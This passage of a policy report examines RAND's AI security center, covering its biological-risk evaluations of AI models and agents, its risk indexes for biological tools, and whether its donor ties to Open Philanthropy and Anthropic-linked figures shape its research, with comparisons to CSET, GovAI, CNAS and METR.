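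A later remark by CAST's director, Sella Nevo, makes the testimony look worse. In RAND's July 2026 interview, Nevo said that when the evaluations began "three years ago, AI models couldn't really do much". That would be July 2023, two months before Alstott testified. Nevo was contrasting those models with far more capable ones, so the remark was probably loose, but it is very hard to reconcile with Alstott's warning that existing models could help to cause pandemics. RAND influenced the order before it had experimental evidence, and the warning to the Senate was stronger than that evidence later justified.

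### Later findings of higher risk

RAND's later work found more cause for concern. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 and reported that all gave accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory task relevant to weapons. They argued that other safety assessments relied too heavily on "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from written instructions. Their evidence, drawn from conversations with the models and historical cases, shows that the models could give good instructions, but it doesn't measure how much better a person would do with a model than with the internet alone.

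A trial by another organization, Active Site, suggests that this gap matters. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes 153 people with minimal laboratory experience who had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use models from mid-2025. The models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks, though the group that had them did better on 16 of 17 steps. Good instructions seem to have helped a little, but less than Brent and McKelvey's conversations might suggest. Both studies used models that are now well out of date.

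CAST has since moved from chatbots to agents, which can use software and carry out a series of steps. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on choosing and operating specialized design software that normally requires an expert. Many scored around 80 percent when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The models could operate two tools, though most did so inconsistently. Models available only through their developers' services often refused or ran into content filters. mattsbiodefense noted that the most successful model was GLM-5.1, whose developer publishes its weights. This also limits what RAND's security levels can achieve, since they protect weights from theft and anyone can download these.

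*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many standard benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks. A company that relied on the easier tasks could miss those gains.

### From evaluations to users

The Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools assesses the specialized software itself. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, surveyed more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries and analyzed 57 of the most advanced. They rated 13 "red", a high priority for safeguards, and 15 "amber", in need of case-by-case review. Many of the riskiest were fully open source. Lee and colleagues cite the index, but they work at CAST, so the citation shows continuity in RAND's research more than outside adoption.

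RAND is now building a continuously updated successor. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes public summaries, a risk calculator for developers, and detailed assessments reserved for trusted governments. The restriction is sensible because a detailed list of the most dangerous tools would also help attackers, but it will make the observatory's influence harder to see.

Canary is CAST's project with METR. RAND's *Canary* page promises evaluation methods that AI developers can use before releasing a model, and results shared with other researchers. Nevo reported in July 2026 that models could work with remotely operated laboratories, with no humans involved, to design and make "a variety of potentially concerning products", and that they were getting closer to making pathogens on their own. Canary had also shown that tests using agents reveal abilities that earlier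 tests missed. If these findings hold up, they are far more alarming than those of the 2024 experiment.

Nevo said that this work had helped to inform industry and governments about testing open-source models, but named no company or agency. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that also tests AI models, was more specific in its *2025 in Review*, which states that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited its evaluations in their risk frameworks or in model cards, the reports that accompany new models. The review also says that participants in a House committee hearing referred to one of SecureBio's tests. Both accounts are self-reported, but readers can check SecureBio's claim about citations against the companies' documents.

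## Do its funding ties undermine its work, and how does it compare with other institutes?

Donors with ties to Anthropic have given RAND tens of millions of dollars for work on emerging technology, and this funding has influenced which risks it studies. There is much less evidence that the funding has changed RAND's findings. Some of the institutes that could check CAST's work take money from the same source, so their agreement with CAST is weaker evidence that its work is sound than it might seem.

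### Who pays

CAST's largest known donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The first of these gifts to RAND came in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the largest single gift of that year. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a third-party copy of the grantmaker's database, lists the most recent gift.

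| Award date | Amount | Use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training, research fund | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same, plus RAND's graduate school and a China research center | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training, research fund | Good Ventures |
| 2024, probably July | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
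| August 2024 | $6 million | TASP | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary | Longterm Wiki |

These gifts add up to $42 million, but the list is probably incomplete. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a compilation of American tax filings, shows nine grants from Good Ventures totaling $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024, about $10 million more than the gifts above from those years. The difference may include grants for other subjects, such as biosecurity.

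Only the gifts for TASP and Canary, $16 million in all, clearly went to CAST or its predecessors. Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend every gift except the one for Canary, and he put some of the money into work outside CAST.

RAND as a whole does not depend on these donors. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal 2025. Federal agencies supplied about 71 percent of that, contributions came to $59.2 million and foundations added $32.2 million. Spread over the years they cover, Open Philanthropy's gifts amount to a few percent of RAND's income. Their share of CAST's income is probably much larger, but that document gives no separate budget for the center.

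RAND's donors of at least $100,000 in fiscal 2025 include Coefficient Giving, Longview, the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. All four support work on catastrophic risks from AI. Tallinn also gave $1 million specifically to TASP in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. RAND's funders also include the Charles Koch Foundation and the Stand Together Trust, whose politics are quite different. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear on RAND's lists, but some donors give through large charitable funds such as Fidelity Charitable, and RAND then names only the fund.

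RAND's disclosure is weaker for Canary. The Audacious Project, a funding collaborative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for the joint project, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). RAND's page about Canary credits the Audacious Project, RAND's discretionary research funds and unnamed "partner collaborations". It does not mention Open Philanthropy, one of the project's main donors, whose $10 million gift may have been part of the Audacious money or separate from it.

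### The critics' case

Senator Ted Cruz made the best-known version of the case in his September 2024 letter to Matheny, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. He argued that RAND had close ties to the AI companies that stood to gain from Biden's executive order. Matheny had a seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, had served on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023, and it also funded the Horizon Institute, which places AI staff in federal agencies and at think tanks, including RAND. Matheny also sat on Horizon's board.

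Parts of the letter are poor. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies" and spent several paragraphs accusing RAND of helping the Biden administration censor social media. He based this accusation on RAND's work for the Department of Homeland Security and a paper on AI and misinformation, not on its research on model weights or biological weapons. But he also asked RAND to name everyone whose pay for work at RAND had come from another organization since January 2021. That request was sensible because a list of funders alone does not show which researchers depend on which donor.

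Cruz could have made the point about Anthropic more forcefully. Moskovitz was a major investor in the company's first funding round, in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Tallinn led that round. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended both of Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND, was probably a director of Anthropic when he did so. He left its board in 2024, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*.

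Other critics worried about Open Philanthropy's wider funding network. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing a Politico investigation in *Fortune*, wrote that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A congressional aide paid by Open Philanthropy might therefore rely on a RAND report that Open Philanthropy had also helped fund.

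In December 2023, the House Science Committee raised concerns about RAND's work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. VentureBeat reported the following month that the concerns were about a possible partnership on AI research. Such a partnership would matter more than an ordinary RAND report because companies and agencies often treat NIST's guidance as authoritative. A donor's priorities could then affect official standards even if no official had chosen those priorities.

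The critics make three separate accusations: that donors choose CAST's questions, that donors distort its findings, and that its work favors Anthropic.

### Do donors choose the questions?

CAST's funding ties undermine its work to a large extent. Open Philanthropy made its gifts under a program on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and its Canary gift paid for research on dangerous capabilities. RAND says it uses philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. This is a good reason to accept donations, but it also gives donors a lot of say in which of those questions RAND can afford to study.

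In its account of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy gives Matheny more of the credit. It wrote of the first gift that it had been impressed with his earlier work on technology and security, including in the White House, and that RAND could use the money to great effect. Giving a president money to spend freely gives a donor less control than commissioning a particular report, but a donor who chooses to fund a president with similar priorities needs to give few instructions.

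The more serious version of the complaint is that work on long-term risks displaces work on present harms. Critics cited by VentureBeat feared that a focus on catastrophe would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity. Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, told VentureBeat that once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, every other risk seems insignificant. A related criticism is that people in the field think too much alike. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the charge of a "near-monoculture" to the field's roots in a small intellectual community formed around early writing on AI risk. They also point out that some of the dangers the field studies may only appear in the future, so researchers get little feedback on whether their strategies work.

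The evidence for displacement is weaker than the evidence that donors set priorities. Campos and Schiff observe that research on AI ethics, which covers bias, transparency and accountability, has been unusually successful at getting governments' attention, and that official AI strategies very often include large sections on it. Biden's order had sections on workers, civil rights and privacy alongside the one RAND helped write. The critics also disagree about what RAND neglects. VentureBeat's sources thought the movement paid too little attention to misinformation, while Cruz attacked RAND for publishing on it.

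Still, the number of reports on a risk partly reflects what donors wanted to know about, and this can mislead people who read only the results. An official who sees many careful reports on stolen model weights and engineered pathogens may conclude that experts have compared all the risks of AI and found these to be the worst.

### Do donors bend the findings?

No one has shown a donor changing a CAST result. The strongest evidence against donor influence is RAND's 2024 biological experiment, which found no significant uplift. A donor worried about AI and pandemics would presumably have preferred a more alarming result, but RAND published it after another RAND program oversaw its review.

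RAND has also delivered bad news to a large donor outside AI. In 2018 it published a study of more than 500 pages on a teaching initiative backed by the Gates Foundation, one of RAND's funders. The study found that the initiative had failed to improve graduation rates, teachers' effectiveness or the retention of the best teachers, according to *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners*, an August 2020 article. However, the researchers and managers involved were not those who now run CAST.

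RAND's statement that its research is "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" is much weaker evidence. Every think tank wants readers to believe this, and saying it doesn't guarantee it. Marek Posard, a RAND sociologist, gave a somewhat better defense, telling VentureBeat that effective altruism was not "particularly helpful" for AI policy and that RAND's mix of disciplines and backgrounds would frustrate anyone who tried to push an ideological agenda there. His comments show at least that a RAND researcher could criticize the donors' movement in the press.

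Researchers who already agree with their donors could also produce biased work without any pressure from them. VentureBeat's reporter found that Sella Nevo, now CAST's director, and a second RAND researcher on model weights both had close ties to the effective altruism community. People who share a worldview may honestly ask similar questions, choose similar tests and find the same results plausible. Jeff Alstott's 2023 warning to the Senate went further than the evidence RAND later collected, as such a bias would predict, but that is one case, and nothing suggests that a donor asked for the warning. A conflict-of-interest policy would not remove this kind of shared bias, and reviewers with different assumptions would be more likely to catch it.

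### Does the work favor Anthropic?

The personal ties were closest around the time of Biden's executive order. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* named Matheny as one of five initial trustees. Cruz's letter dates the announcement to 19 September 2023, the day Alstott testified to the Senate. Biden signed the order on 30 October, and Matheny left the trust in December. According to an Anthropic note quoted in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), he left to preempt potential conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work.

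Cruz was therefore wrong to call Matheny a current trustee in September 2024, nine months after Matheny resigned. But the correction doesn't help RAND much, because Matheny was a trustee while RAND was advising the White House on rules that would apply to Anthropic.

The trustees had no financial stake in the company, so Matheny could not have made money through the trust from a favorable rule, but a trustee may still want the company to succeed. Anthropic said the trust could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had reason to secure their models against nation-states before racing to market. RAND was studying the same problem at the time. Matheny may simply have held the same view in both roles, but he should not have held both roles while RAND was helping with the order.

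Moskovitz has since moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. The Washington Examiner reported that he did this in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer profits personally if Anthropic does well, but this does not remove the tie completely, because the charity has more to give away when the shares rise in value.

Some of RAND's proposals might help Anthropic against its competitors. Controls on chip exports fit the policy Anthropic has urged on the Trump administration, and a rule requiring every developer to guard its weights would hurt a company that publishes its weights more than one that sells access to them. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of the competitor AI21 Labs, told VentureBeat that weights "aren’t necessarily the key enabler of bad actors". Nick Frosst of Cohere, another competitor, said his company protects its weights because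 of the business risk, not because of any threat to humanity. Both companies still kept their weights secret, so they disagreed with RAND mainly about how much protection the danger justified.

Other proposals would have burdened Anthropic. Alstott's proposed power to stop unsafe releases would have applied to Anthropic's models too, and Anthropic would not commit to SL4 unilaterally. Google, a competitor of Anthropic, now uses RAND's levels, but its support is not fully independent because it also owns part of Anthropic.

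Open Philanthropy, RAND and Anthropic have overlapping personnel ties. Holden Karnofsky, for example, co-founded Open Philanthropy before advising on RAND's model-weights report and leading Anthropic's 2026 policy revision. Anthropic later had to back away publicly from the standard RAND chose, so the standard is unlikely to have been a favor to the company. The overlap is a reason to examine RAND's security recommendations carefully, but they do not seem designed to help one company.

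### CAST and its peers

The obvious comparison is with Matheny's former center at Georgetown, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). GovAI, CNAS and METR also work on overlapping subjects. No sound ranking of these institutes exists. Citation counts would favor older institutes that publish a lot and leave out private advice to officials. The figures in the table measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

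| Institute | Host | Known funding and size | Main work | Best-documented policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | RAND | Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and others; about 75 full-time staff | AI security, biological risk, compute | RAND helped to draft part of Biden's AI order |
| CSET | Georgetown University | $97 million from Open Philanthropy in 2019–2021, almost all its funding | Security and emerging technology | A senior researcher helped to design chip export controls while at the White House |
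| GovAI | Independent | $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy in October 2024, among other support | AI governance, including company safety frameworks | None clearly traceable to it |
| CNAS | Independent | $101,187 from Open Philanthropy in 2021, among other support | Defense and national security | None clearly traceable to it alone; its chip proposals overlap with RAND's |
| METR | Independent | About $17 million through Canary, among other support | Testing AI models | None clearly traceable to it; its work is aimed largely at developers |

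CSET has probably had a larger effect on policy than CAST, though mostly through people who went into government. Matheny took senior posts in the White House in 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan, who had directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. A Semafor report quoted by the Washington Examiner called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the restrictions on chip exports to China. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month.

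Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, so his connection to CSET does not show that its donors dictated the policy. CSET's influence is also hard to measure, because the White House might have hired Buchanan for his expertise wherever he had worked before. CAST's influence is easier to trace, through documents such as company safety frameworks and the executive order.

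RAND depends much less on a single donor than CSET did in those years. It is also now more clearly separate from Anthropic than CNAS is. Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, had joined its trust, and a 2026 comment under Stein-Perlman's post lists him as one of its three remaining members. CNAS therefore has the kind of tie to Anthropic that Matheny gave up in 2023.

Sharing a funder also makes agreement among these institutes weaker evidence that they are right. Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $2.5 million in October 2024 and funded a CNAS group on the risks of military AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*. When RAND and CNAS both recommend controls built into chips, legislators have reason not to treat the recommendations as wholly independent. Both institutes may be right, but support from engineers, chipmakers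 or researchers without the same donor would be more persuasive.

The institutes share a funder but do not agree about everything. In an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund criticized Anthropic for dropping its commitment to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. They argued that this made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that if Anthropic thinks only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation. GovAI published the analysis even though it had taken money from a grantmaker whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic.
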